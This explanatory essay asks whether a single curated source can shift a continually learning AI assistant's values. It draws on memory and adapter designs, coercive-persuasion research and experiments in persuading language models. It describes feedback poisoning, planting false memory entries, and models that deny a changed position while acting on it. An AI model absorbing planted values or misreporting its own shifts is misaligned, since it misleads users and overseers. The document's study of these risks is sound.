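# Can one information source reshape the values of an AI assistant that keeps learning?

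## What does it mean for an assistant to keep learning, and for its values to drift?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program built around a large language model. The developer first trains the model to predict text, using an enormous amount of it, and then to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Until recently, a model's weights did not change after release, and nothing a user typed in one conversation affected the next. Assistants now store notes about their users, developers train later versions on what users typed, and some researchers want to retrain each user's copy overnight.

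All of this falls under continual learning: any process by which what a deployed model meets in use lastingly changes its later behaviour. Machine-learning researchers usually mean something narrower. In the standard definition, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give in their survey of the field, a model with weights θ meets tasks 1 to T one after another, each with its own data D, and training looks for weights that keep the total error low:

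$$\text{choose } \theta \text{ to minimise } \; L_1(\theta) + L_2(\theta) + \cdots + L_T(\theta)$$

Each L is the model's average error on one task's data, or how far its answers fall from the wanted ones. The classic problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task severely worsens performance on the old ones. The formula does not account for who supplied the data, and it protects a model's honesty or fairness only if someone has included those among the tasks. Chen and colleagues set aside a stage for this, called continual alignment, in which the developer keeps adjusting the model to changing preferences and safety rules. Someone other than the developer could also steer the model in this way.

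Suppose a campaign group with firm views and a few thousand members sets up an assistant for its own use. For a year, the assistant reads only the group's publications and talks only to its members, who ask for summaries, speeches and advice about quarrels in the local branch. Nobody tries to trick it. In the first week, it would have described the views of the group's critics fairly and helped a member who wanted to leave write the letter. Would it still do both after a year? The group is a curated source, a group that chooses most of what the assistant reads or hears on a subject. Its influence depends first on which parts of the assistant a year of such material can change.

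### Four routes from use to behaviour

Everything reaches the model through its context, the text it is given when it answers. That text can come from the member typing, the administrator who drafts the standing instructions, or the author of any document the assistant opens. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a law firm's guide to AI memory, explains that even a single chat is continuous only because the application sends the history, or a summary of it, with each new message. Text in the context affects the assistant for as long as the session lasts, and opening a new chat undoes the effect.

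In long sessions, an assistant loses what it learned from the conversation sooner, because the application has to compress old material to make room. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in ten artificial software-development conversations. The researchers summarised each conversation to a sixth of its length, added new work, and did this three times. A small model answered 90.1% of questions about the original conversation when it had the full text, 43.2% after the first round, 36.8% after the third, and 11.8% with no context. After three rounds, the model kept about half of the gain from having seen the conversation on questions about the user's standing preferences, and roughly three-tenths on questions about project facts. This suggests that summaries preserve a user's preferences better than facts from the conversation, but only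 tentatively, because the preferences tested were about coding and ways of working.

A memory store is text or data saved from earlier sessions that the application puts back into the context later. Users can dictate entries, but applications increasingly write them unprompted. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes this change in ChatGPT. Saved memories in 2024 relied on cues such as "remember", a background process began drawing on past chats in April 2025, and a stronger version of that process became the foundation of the whole system in June 2026. Anything that reaches the chats can therefore reach the memory store, and so can honest mistakes. In an example from Loomba and Leong, a user asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user no longer has a gluten allergy.

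An entry lasts until someone edits or deletes it, or the application revises it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* warns that deleting a chat leaves the resulting memories in place. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* advises users who want to fully remove a saved memory to delete the entry, the chat where it began, and any file or connected app that repeats it.

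Adapting an assistant's weights to one user is a deeper form of learning. Dennis and colleagues built a pipeline meant to run every night. A language model reads the day's conversations, extracts facts, corrections and preferences, and turns each one into twenty short invented dialogues of the sort the user might have in future. Fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on those dialogues produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones, which stay unchanged. The next morning, the model starts with an empty context. Tested under that condition, the adapted model answered 80.4% of the test questions correctly. On standing preferences it reached 94.3%, slightly better than the same model with the full conversation in view (91.1%). That category includes how the user wants the model to handle uncertainty and disagreement, which is close to a value.

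The user changes these weights only indirectly, through what the extracting model selects. Because the extraction runs three times and picks up different framings of the same point, each idea ends up in some 40 to 60 paraphrased dialogues. If members of the campaign group remarked that criticism of the leadership is ill-informed, and the extractor recorded this as a settled view, the assistant would be trained on the remark dozens of times by the next morning. The change lasts until further training overwrites it or someone removes the adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model but also discards everything useful the assistant learned, and a single bad lesson can't be deleted separately like a line of text.

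The weights shared by all users change when the developer trains a new version on conversations and preference feedback (ratings such as thumbs up or down). Millions of people can contribute, but each supplies a tiny share of the data, and the developer decides what to include. A group might coordinate its ratings to gain a bigger share, an attack called feedback poisoning. A change lasts for the life of the model version, and possibly longer if successors train on the same data. Users cannot reverse it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says only that new conversations will stay out of training after a user opts out.

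### What counts as value drift

Value drift is a lasting change in what a model treats as good, permitted or important. The developer did not intend the change, and it appears in the model's choices as well as its statements. Several things in the campaign group's assistant could look like value drift without meeting this definition.

After a few months, the assistant's tone may change as it picks up the group's idiom, including its slogans and its way of addressing members. The assistant may also start to assert that the group's disputed figures are correct. This is a belief shift, a change in what a model says is true or right, or in the choices that imply it, which may or may not last. A belief shift can be an improvement, since the group may be right about its figures. It can also lead to bad conduct without any change in values. For example, an assistant convinced that a critic is a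 paid liar could dismiss the critic because it still values honesty. Conduct alone therefore doesn't show whether the assistant's values have changed. Correcting the belief and checking whether the conduct recovers gives better evidence.

Drift also differs from obeying an instruction. If an administrator tells the assistant to recommend only the group's own books, it will do so until the administrator deletes the instruction. Drift would show in what the assistant did when no instruction applied and something was at stake. For example, it might stall when a member asks for help with a resignation letter, or drop every critic from a reading list when a newcomer asks for a balanced one. Researchers who study coercive persuasion, the organised effort to change people's beliefs by controlling their surroundings, company and rewards, distinguish compliance from conversion on much the same grounds.

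Memory stores make this line hard to draw. A note is loaded into the context at every session, so an assistant that follows it could seem to be obeying a fresh instruction each time, and the underlying model has not changed. But members deal with the model and its notes together. If that combination treats outsiders' interests as unimportant month after month, without anyone having asked for it, the change is lasting, unintended and visible in its choices. It seems right to call this shallow drift, which can be reversed by deleting the notes.

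The definition also leaves open whether a change is for the worse. A 2026 forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, discusses what the researcher Richard Ngo named value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The post's examples include extending moral concern to animals and committing mass murder to end suffering. Either would be drift if the developer had not intended it, but intent can be unclear. The same post quotes the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values and invites Claude to reflect on them and report disagreement. A developer who asks for reflection has intended some change without knowing what it will be.

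An assistant's values can also drift without anyone trying to persuade it. An assistant that learns on the job takes on whatever traits score well there, and the post compares this to people paid by the billable hour, who can grow less honest about how they spend their time. If the campaign group's assistant learned from members' satisfaction, it could come to flatter the group. If many copies of an assistant shared one memory store, a value that one copy picked up could pass to the others, which the post calls memetic spread.

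### How far an update can go, and whether anyone can read it

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the danger of these changes depends on whether the updates are bounded and whether they are legible. Bounded updates keep the assistant within some distance of the version that the developer tested before release, rather than letting it move arbitrarily far. Legible updates, such as a text file of memories, let a person or a monitoring program read what the assistant has retained. Changes in weights are mostly opaque, though the post allows that researchers may learn to interpret some of them. The post treats both properties as matters of degree.

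When an assistant's updates are bounded and legible, an overseer can notice a worrying entry and remove the memories to restore the tested model. The overseer can do neither if the updates are unbounded and opaque. Testing before release also becomes less useful once an assistant has months of experience, because a tester would have to invent a memory with the same long chains of cause and effect that real use produces.

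Text also has weaknesses. According to the post, files are easy to copy, so a persona (the character a model presents) that is stored in files can spread without anyone stealing the weights. A reader can also understand an entry without seeing what it will do, and its length is a poor guide to how much it can change an assistant. For example, following "Prefers answers based on the organisation's own publications" for a year would cut the assistant off from every source that might contradict the group, even though the entry looks harmless. This is the kind of isolation that matters for persuasion.

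An adapter's size is also a poor guide to how much it can change a model's behaviour. The adapter that Dennis and colleagues trained is tiny compared with the model, which limits how much it can store. But they envisage weeks and months of nightly training, and the storage limit doesn't restrict how far behaviour can drift from the tested version over that time. Some outside check would have to limit the drift.

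### What the leading assistants did in late 2026

In May 2026 Dennis and colleagues wrote that production assistants "overwhelmingly leave user weights frozen". That still held in November for the big general-purpose assistants. According to Loomba and Leong, the idea that chatting changes the underlying model is "almost never" right. The developers say they personalise assistants by storing notes and retrieving past chats. The shared weights do learn from users, but on the developer's schedule. The table draws on the OpenAI documents already named, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* and *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

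| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the memory | Summary built in the background, plus saved items and past chats | Short files by topic, written during the chat | Memory summary, plus insights drawn from past chats |
| What the user can read and correct | The summary, which may omit details | Every file | The summary |
| Training on personal chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | While the "Keep activity" setting is on |
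| Effect of rating an answer | The whole conversation may go into training, even after an opt-out | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | With the setting off, feedback can still bring in the last 24 hours of chats |

These memories are fairly legible by the forum post's measure, and Claude's are the most legible. ChatGPT's are a little less legible than they look. OpenAI states that neither the summary nor the list of sources under an answer necessarily shows everything that shaped the answer, and it sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw from past chats.

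How the campaign group's conversations could affect an assistant depends largely on the kind of account. If the group bought a business plan from OpenAI, its conversations would by default not be used for training, so they could affect the assistant only through the context and the memory store. On Claude's plans for organisations, owners decide whether memory is available but cannot read or edit a member's entries. Claude also leaves politics and religious beliefs out of memory, and so much of what the group discusses, unless the individual user opts in. Google, by contrast, states that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise answers when memory is on. If members used personal accounts instead, their conversations could also be used to train the shared weights.

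To get weights of its own, the group would have to look beyond the standard products. It could train an open model itself. Dennis and colleagues say their method is meant for a single consumer graphics card, although their own runs used data-centre chips. Or the group could go to a newer company. In *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri offers firms AIs built from their own data that "keep learning from real work". It lists upgraded tools and models among the results, which could mean retrained weights or just a switch to a better model. First Person Labs, a startup, is betting that models can become more personal than note-taking makes them (profiled in Hornstein, *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, November 2026).

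According to the forum post, the large companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release assistants whose updates are both unbounded and opaque, especially if readable memory proves good enough for most office work. The post predicts, though, that open-source developers will release agents with unbounded updates once continual learning is widespread. If those agents turned out to be much more capable, the large companies would be under pressure to follow.

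## What is coercive persuasion, and how often did it change people's values?

The idea that captors can remake a person's values by controlling that person's entire environment became famous during the Korean War (1950–1953). American prisoners signed peace petitions for their Chinese captors, and some confessed to waging germ warfare. Western missionaries who had been held in Chinese prisons and had confessed there to espionage arrived in Hong Kong no longer sure what they believed. The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English for such cases, and many readers took it to mean an irresistible technique, perhaps one based on Pavlov's experiments with dogs.

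Researchers who interviewed the released prisoners found that the methods were more ordinary. *Brainwashing*, a 1960 paper by the MIT psychologist Edgar Schein, traced them to the decades when the Chinese Communist Party was too weak to rule by force and had to win over peasants and captured soldiers. Once in power, the party set up study groups of ten or twelve people in villages, factories, schools and jails. A member could voice doubts about the official view, and the others then had to argue for it until everyone agreed. Translators usually call the programme "thought reform", but Schein called it "coercive persuasion".

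### How the method worked

*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, draws on seventeen months of interviews in Hong Kong with 25 Westerners, most of them only days out of prison, and 15 Chinese who had gone through thought reform in universities or "revolutionary colleges". Twelve of the Westerners were Catholic priests and five were American. In every case Lifton found both confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past "evil", and re-education. The first of the eight themes he drew from these cases is "milieu control", in which the authorities decide what a person can read and hear and whom they can talk to. Eventually this control extends to what people will admit to themselves.

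Schein divided the process into stages. In the first, unfreezing, the prison weakened whatever supported the prisoner's existing views. He got no mail and no non-Communist newspapers. He shared a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform, sincerely believed he was guilty, and pressured him day and night for weeks or months. If he was in manacles, he depended on his cellmates to help him eat.

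The second stage, changing, began when the prisoner came to see his cellmates as real people who were trying to improve themselves. He formed a bond with one or two and learned to judge his own past by their standards. The authorities wanted him to see that an innocent letter home about a trip through farm country had given economic intelligence to the enemy, rather than to invent a confession. The third stage, usually called refreezing, determined whether these changes lasted. Schein thought this depended on how well the new attitudes fitted the person's other values and whether people back home supported them.

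Albert Biderman, in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), summarised the interrogators' methods in a chart of eight: isolation, monopolisation of perception, exhaustion, threats, occasional indulgences, displays of omnipotence, degradation, and the enforcement of trivial demands. He deliberately left out torture. Interrogators who beat a man while trying to get a confession were particularly likely to fail completely. Biderman chose a title that limited the chart to ways of getting compliance. He treated teaching a prisoner what to confess, and how to sound sincere, as a separate and much harder problem.

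Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had studied returned prisoners in the 1950s, later applied these ideas to religious groups. In *Cults in Our Midst* (1995), written with Janja Lalich, she listed six conditions. The group keeps recruits unaware that it is changing them a step at a time, controls their time and surroundings, and makes them feel powerless. It uses rewards and punishments to suppress their old behaviour, and again to teach them new behaviour. It also has a closed system of logic that allows no criticism. None of these conditions requires physical confinement, which is why Singer's version caused much more argument than Lifton's or Schein's.

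### How many prisoners changed

In 1957 a newspaper item, *Brainwashing in Korea*, reported an Air Force surgeon's claim that about 70% of captured American soldiers had become traitors. The official count was far lower. According to the Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War's *POW: The Fight Continues After the Battle* (1955), the enemy captured 7,190 Americans, of whom 4,428 survived, and the services found grounds to suspect at most 192, or one in 23 survivors, of serious offences against their comrades or country.

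Much of the gap comes from what people counted as collaboration. Estimates ran from 10% to 70% of prisoners, and Schein considered them meaningless because the criterion was so unclear. For example, the camps delivered some letters home only if the writer had included a line of peace propaganda, and it was unclear whether adding that line counted as collaboration. On heavier demands, the prisoners split roughly in half. Interrogators pressed 78 men to sign germ-warfare confessions, and 38 signed.

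The committee called the share of sincere converts "infinitesimal", and Schein wrote that there was virtually no ideological conversion among the prisoners of war. Twenty-one Americans refused to go home when the war ended, about one for every 210 survivors. Some of them may not have been converts, since any who had informed on fellow prisoners had good reason to fear a court martial if they went home.

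Biderman's study of captured airmen shows in more detail the same gap between what men did and what they believed. Of the 235 Air Force men who came back, about half had faced an attempt to extort a false confession. Biderman ranked responses on a scale from refusing to talk at all to accepting one's guilt as literally true and making choices that show complete identification with the captor. Only a few of the airmen were subjected to the full coercive treatment, and none of them reached the far end of the scale. Almost all mixed resistance with compliance, for example by writing a confession and then refusing to sign it, or by filling it with obvious contradictions.

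The civilian prisons had more success, but with far fewer people. Schein estimated that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the whole process, and that nearly all the successes came from one prison in Peking with unusually skilled staff. Lasting conversion was rare even there. Of the Americans who showed Communist influence on release, several later wondered how they could have believed what they had professed, and several wavered between the two sides. Several others changed for good. They still believed they had committed the crimes they had confessed to, and they tried to live by the ethical principles they had learned in prison. Schein thought lasting change required both a highly effective group cell and some predisposition in the prisoner.

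Lifton revisited many of his Western subjects three or four years later and found that they had generally recovered. The clearest exception was a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, who still defended his captors although every colleague around him disagreed. Lifton suspected that their opposition made him more stubborn. The follow-up chapters name two apparent converts, Simon and a Miss Darrow. Two in 25 is not a reliable success rate, because Lifton interviewed whoever came through Hong Kong and agreed to talk, and many of his Chinese subjects had left China because they disliked thought reform.

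The follow-up visits also showed that people are poor judges of how they have changed. One bishop now remembered himself as a hero who had always outwitted his jailers, but Lifton knew from their earlier talks that this was false. Father Simon's memory had shifted the other way, and he now denied that his captors had treated him brutally.

Nearly all of these figures describe people after the control had ended. Freed prisoners went home to newspapers, relatives and colleagues that contradicted what they had learned in prison. The campaign group's assistant, by contrast, could keep learning from its curated source for as long as the group runs it. The closest human comparison is the Chinese population, which lived under the system for years. Schein saw massive outward conformity there, but also a burst of criticism as soon as Mao invited it in the Hundred Flowers campaign, which suggests that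 many people had conformed without being convinced. He judged the effects uneven and hard to measure.

### Joining and leaving new religious movements

In the 1970s, worried parents began to accuse groups such as the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, of brainwashing. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the church in Britain (Barker, 2011). She drew a random sample from a complete list of British members and interviewed them for eight hours or more at a time. She also gave questionnaires to members and control groups, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks.

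Her figures suggest that people could resist the church's technique. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), hosts at the church's two-day workshops never left guests alone and showered them with compliments. Only 10% of attendees joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later, so more than half of those who joined had left full-time membership by then.

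Defenders of the brainwashing theory reply that a low recruitment rate shows only that the first weekend fails to recruit most people, not what months inside the group do to those who stay. That seems fair, but it weakens the theory considerably. If the people who stay are those whom the message already suited, then predisposition explains much of any change in values, as Schein found in the prisons.

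### The dispute in psychology and the courts

American courts had to decide whether juries could hear testimony about coercive persuasion. At the 1976 trial of Patty Hearst, an heiress who had joined the armed group that kidnapped her, the judge kept Singer's testimony from the jury, which convicted Hearst of bank robbery. Singer later testified in civil suits by former members of religious groups. She and the sociologist Richard Ofshe also wrote a paper on how the newer groups differed from the older programmes. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* argued that the newer groups target a person's core sense of self, while the older programmes had mostly targeted political and social opinions.

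In 1983 the American Psychological Association agreed to set up a task force on the subject, chaired by Singer. Its final draft, Singer (1986), *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion and Control*, concluded that such techniques had seriously harmed thousands of people. In a covering memo, *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, Thomas (1986) told the task force that members of the responsible board mostly thought it a good report, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope.

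In February 1987 the association signed a brief to the California Supreme Court against Singer's theory, in a suit that two former Unification Church members had brought. In March the American Psychological Association (1987) asked to withdraw from the brief because its directors had learned that its own task force was still studying the question. In May the association's board rejected the task force's report after two outside experts and two board members had reviewed it. The board wrote that the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur".

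The two sides have disputed the meaning of that rejection ever since. In *Liar, Liar*, Introvigne represents the scholars of religion who regard Singer's theory as discredited. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, an article in a journal closer to Singer's side, examines such claims, including one made at a 1997 press conference that the board had placed mind-control theories outside accepted psychological science. The board's own statement in the memo was weaker: it faulted the report but added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. By 1989 the American Psychological Association was describing the rejection more harshly, as a finding that the report lacked scientific merit.

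The court record is more mixed than either side suggests. In 1988 the California Supreme Court let the former members' fraud claims go to trial. In 1990 a federal judge refused to let Singer and Ofshe testify about brainwashing, ruling that their field did not generally accept the theory, and most American courts have followed that ruling. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki objected that his discipline had blacklisted the concept, and argued that too many former members had described the experience for it to be imaginary.

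Much of the dispute was about free will. The lawyers needed to know whether an adult who could have left a group had really chosen to stay, and no survey of members could settle that. A narrower question is whether a controlled supply of information changes what someone says and does, and an experiment can answer that for a language model.

### Three mechanisms, and what would count against each

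The CIA's anonymous *Book Review of Coercive Persuasion by Edgar H. Schein* advised readers to distrust anyone with a simple explanation of how thought reform worked. But it did highlight that prisoners heard their captors' view incessantly and had very little chance to get independent information. The captors also habitually started with small demands. A curated source could apply all three mechanisms to an assistant without imprisonment.

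Isolation from contradicting sources badly damaged prisoners' judgement in the camps. Schein thought many prisoners collaborated without realising it, because spies and informers had made it impossible to talk anything over with a friend. But isolation made very few converts. For language models, the prediction is that an assistant that reads only one source on a disputed subject will move towards that source's values, and further than an identical assistant that also reads the source's critics. The prediction fails if adding the critics makes no difference, or if the assistant repeats the source's claims but still treats the source's opponents as fairly as before.

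The evidence on whether repetition persuades people is mixed. Prisoners of war had to attend lectures every day, but the lectures mostly failed because their errors were so blatant. One lecturer told the Americans that very few of them owned cars. But Schein thought the pressure in group cells was almost impossible to resist once three or more people seemed to have reached the same view independently, and he cited Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in support. The pressure in the cells may have come from the number of seemingly independent sources rather than from repetition.

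The prediction for a model is that it will accept a claim more readily after seeing it many times than after seeing it once, even if the repetitions add no evidence. The prediction is wrong if the later exposures have no effect, or if the model treats thirty paraphrases from one source as one opinion. This matters in practice because the nightly training that Dennis and colleagues built turns a single remark into dozens of dialogues.

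Incremental commitment means getting someone to agree to a small step so that larger steps become easier to accept. According to the blog Global Dashboard's retelling of Schein's findings, the Chinese first got a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then had him write out and sign a list of them, and later had him read it to a discussion group or over the radio. Most men collaborated at some point by doing things "which seemed to them trivial". The trivial demands that Biderman described worked similarly, by building a habit of compliance.

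If models behave this way, an assistant that has made a series of small concessions will grant a final request that it would refuse if asked outright. A fair test also needs a comparison with an assistant that has had an equally long conversation about something harmless. If that assistant grants the request just as often, the result is due to the length of the conversation rather than the concessions.

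### Where a model differs from a prisoner

About half of Biderman's methods have a fairly direct counterpart for an AI assistant.

| Method | Effect on a prisoner | Counterpart for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Removes social support for resisting | Control over what it reads and who talks to it |
| Monopolisation of perception | Removes whatever competes with the captor's message | One source filling the context and the memory store |
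| Exhaustion | Weakens mind and body | None clear: answers may get worse in a very long session, but a new session starts fresh |
| Threats | Create anxiety and despair | None clear: a user can type a threat, but there is no body to harm |
| Occasional indulgences | Reward compliance | Preference feedback, where the developer trains on it |
| Displays of omnipotence | Make resistance look futile | None clear |
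| Degradation | Makes resisting cost more self-respect than giving in | None clear |
| Trivial demands | Build a habit of compliance | A run of small requests |

The gaps matter because exhaustion, fear and physical dependence caused most of the unfreezing. Captors had to break down a prisoner's hostility before he would listen, but a curated source may have much less to break down in an assistant, because its developer has trained it to help whoever is typing. On the other hand, Schein thought that a prisoner changed because he was desperate for company and found it in his cell mates. A model can write as if it felt guilt or friendship, but it is unknown whether anything in it plays the part those feelings played in prisoners.

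Unlike a prisoner, a model can be copied. A developer can give one copy the group's publications, give another a balanced mix of sources, and ask both the same questions. Lifton could not make this comparison, so nobody can know what Father Simon would have believed if the police had not arrested him. Copying also helps the campaign group, which could try its material on a hundred copies, keep whichever wording worked best, and pass the changed assistant on to other branches.

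People can also reset a model to the version its developer released, whereas Lifton's subjects spent years reworking memories they could not set aside.

Directly editing an assistant's memory has no human equivalent. Anyone who can delete an entry from a memory store can also add one, including a false record of the assistant agreeing to something. The interrogators Biderman studied spent two years trying to make one airman compose a confession in his own words, while a member of the campaign group who can edit the assistant's notes could write its confession in a minute.

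## Does a model that hears only one source come to share its values?

A source can mislead a careful reader without printing anything false. Suppose the campaign group claims that a rival organisation pays its critics, and the assistant initially gives the claim even odds. It then reads ten independent reports, each twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, which sets out how evidence should change a probability, each report doubles the odds, so ten reports raise them to 1,024 to 1.

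Those odds are right if the reports reached the assistant by chance, and badly wrong if the group picked them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can state only true facts but is free to leave others out. A buyer who knows this should ask how likely the arguer was to come up with such a list in either case:

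$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{the source shows ten reports, if the claim is true})}{P(\text{the source shows ten reports, if the claim is false})}$$

If the group could have found ten favourable reports either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay even.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose two-thirds of reports on the subject would favour the claim if it were true and one-third if it were false, and the group publishes ten favourable reports whenever it can find ten. If only ten reports exist, the evidence favours the claim by 1,024 to 1. If the group had fifteen to choose from, the figure drops to about 73 to 1, and with thirty it is below 2 to 1. The reader therefore needs to know how many reports the group left out, but the group has no reason to publish that number. An assistant may have learned in training that campaigners are selective, but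 it can't tell how many reports they left out.

All of this concerns beliefs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a one-sided supply of facts also shifts values, and the best one on people involved cable television.

### People who switched news channels

In 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, to watch its rival CNN instead, and published the results as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they used data from smart televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN, then randomly chose some of the viewers who were willing to switch. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 people got $15 an hour to watch CNN during September, and another 459 carried on as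 before. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week. They had to pass quizzes on the programmes to be paid, and typically answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

The two channels had been reporting different facts. According to the researchers' word counts, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, CNN devoted 21,244 words to President Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, and Fox devoted 2,086. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering. They found that CNN did it too, for example by saying much less than Fox about Trump's success in getting Israel and several Arab states to normalise relations.

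After the month, the paid viewers were 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better. They were 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also rated Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel towards someone. They grew more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, but they didn't like CNN any better.

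The viewers' deeper commitments hardly moved. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that attitudes to policing, climate change and race stayed largely the same, and Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how people voted that November. The changes that did occur probably didn't last. Lempinen says they had faded within two months, by which time most participants had gone back to Fox. Kalla was more cautious, telling Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many of the effects seemed to have gone.

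This experiment added a second source to a one-sided news diet, whereas the campaign group would be cutting a model's sources down to one. It was also short, and nobody told the paid viewers to stop watching Fox. Still, it shows that filtering can keep a set of beliefs in place even among people with strong opinions, and that some of those beliefs change once people learn the missing facts. People also drifted back toward their old views when they returned to Fox, which suggests that the campaign group's influence could last because its material would never stop coming.

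### Arguing with a model, and giving it books to read

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask a model for its views, control everything it reads next, and ask again. Jiayi Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, describes one such project, from November 2025, in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026). Geng's team measured stated beliefs by asking models to pick a side, and measured behaviour by giving them a task in which each action implied a view.

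In the first set of tests, two models argued for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or a borderline safety request. In one dilemma, street artists had a permit to assemble in a public square but none for their loudspeakers, and neighbours complained about lost sleep. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers after these discussions. The team then told the persuading model to use only one technique. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when that technique was presenting facts and data, and 65.7% when it was appealing to empathy. Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to persuade, partly because it often refused the borderline requests and convinced the other model that they were harmful. The choice of technique did not significantly affect what either model did when it had to act.

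The 54.7% figure may not show a collapse of values, because the team deliberately wrote the dilemmas to have no obviously right answer and made the model choose one of two sides. A thoughtful person might change sides on many of them after ten rounds of argument with a good opponent. Giving way on the safety requests would be more worrying, but the headline figure combines both kinds of result.

The reading tests are closer to the case of the campaign group's assistant, because nobody tries to persuade the model of anything. Each model got up to 80,000 words from one of fourteen political works and had to summarise the parts that captured its spirit. Seven of the works were conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, and seven were progressive, including Karl Marx's *Capital* and a 2010 speech by Senator Bernie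 Sanders. The model then took sides on 51 political topics, such as gun control and rent freezes. For comparison, the team also gave the models only the title of each work and had them research it on the web. The models had the texts only in context and their weights stayed the same, although AIhub's summary calls the texts training data.

| Model | Stated answers changed after reading | Stated answers changed after own research | Choices changed after reading |
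|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 2% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 11% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 10% | 28% |
| Grok 4 | 27% | 11% | 33% |

These figures are averages over the fourteen works. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, moved most, changing 27.2% of its stated answers after reading and 10.8% after research. GPT-5 had been easier to persuade through argument than Claude but moved less after reading, so resistance to one kind of influence is a poor guide to resistance to the other. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

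A model that found its own sources moved less than one that received a single book. This may be because the single book was the model's only source, or because the research agents took in much less text. They tended to copy only short excerpts from the web, because their developers had restricted them on copyright grounds. The experiment can't separate the variety of sources from the quantity of text. Quantity also seems to matter only up to a point, after which the models' answers generally stayed stable even when the context grew far longer.

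### How much of the change was real

A model can answer the same question differently by chance, so some of these changes would have happened anyway. Geng's team tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero, and it was. But a share can't be negative, so a model that answers inconsistently would pass this test whatever it read. A better baseline would be the share of answers that change when the same model answers the questions twice after reading nothing, or after reading a neutral text of the same length.

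Between 23% and 33% of Gemini's choices changed after each of the fourteen works, whether it had read Machiavelli or a paper on wealth taxes, and a similar share changed after its own research. That looks more like instability than persuasion. Grok 4's results depended much more on the text, with changes ranging from 10% of its choices after Simone de Beauvoir to 70% after the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Random flipping wouldn't explain why the conservative works raised the share of its choices that implied a conservative view by an average of 39 percentage points, from a starting point of 29%.

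The direction of the shifts is therefore better evidence than the headline percentages. Models' stated answers consistently moved towards the politics of what they had read, but far more strongly after conservative texts. The researchers also had models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, where random movements up and down should roughly cancel out. On that measure, the average shift after conservative works ranged from 6% for GPT-5 to 37% for Grok 4, while after progressive works it was close to zero for every model. The researchers think this is probably because the models already leaned progressive and had more room to move the other way. If so, a curated source would appear to have little influence on an assistant that already shared its views and a lot on one that opposed them.

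The researchers also tried to find out which part of a text changed the model's answers. For ten of the topics, they found the sentences closest in meaning to each topic and replaced them with a note that the content had been redacted. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers on these topics after reading three conservative works in full, and still changed 90% with the 200 most relevant sentences redacted. They concluded that the broad framing of a text matters more than what it says about any one issue.

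In the reverse test, Grok 4 saw only the relevant sentences. Ten of them were enough to change 76.7% of its answers, and fifty brought the figure back to 90%. The relevant sentences were therefore very nearly sufficient to produce the shift, though not necessary. Perhaps the model picks up an author's outlook from almost any decent sample of the prose and answers accordingly. If so, removing objectionable passages from what an assistant reads would probably not protect it. But the test covered only thirty answers per condition, and DeepSeek V3.1, the other model tested, had barely shifted in the first place.

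### What the models said and what they did

Stated answers and choices did not always change together. Gemini changed about twice as many choices as statements, though the unsteadiness described above may account for much of that difference. According to AIhub's summary, an agent can deny that its position has changed while using its tools in ways that imply it has. A developer who only interviewed an assistant could miss such a change.

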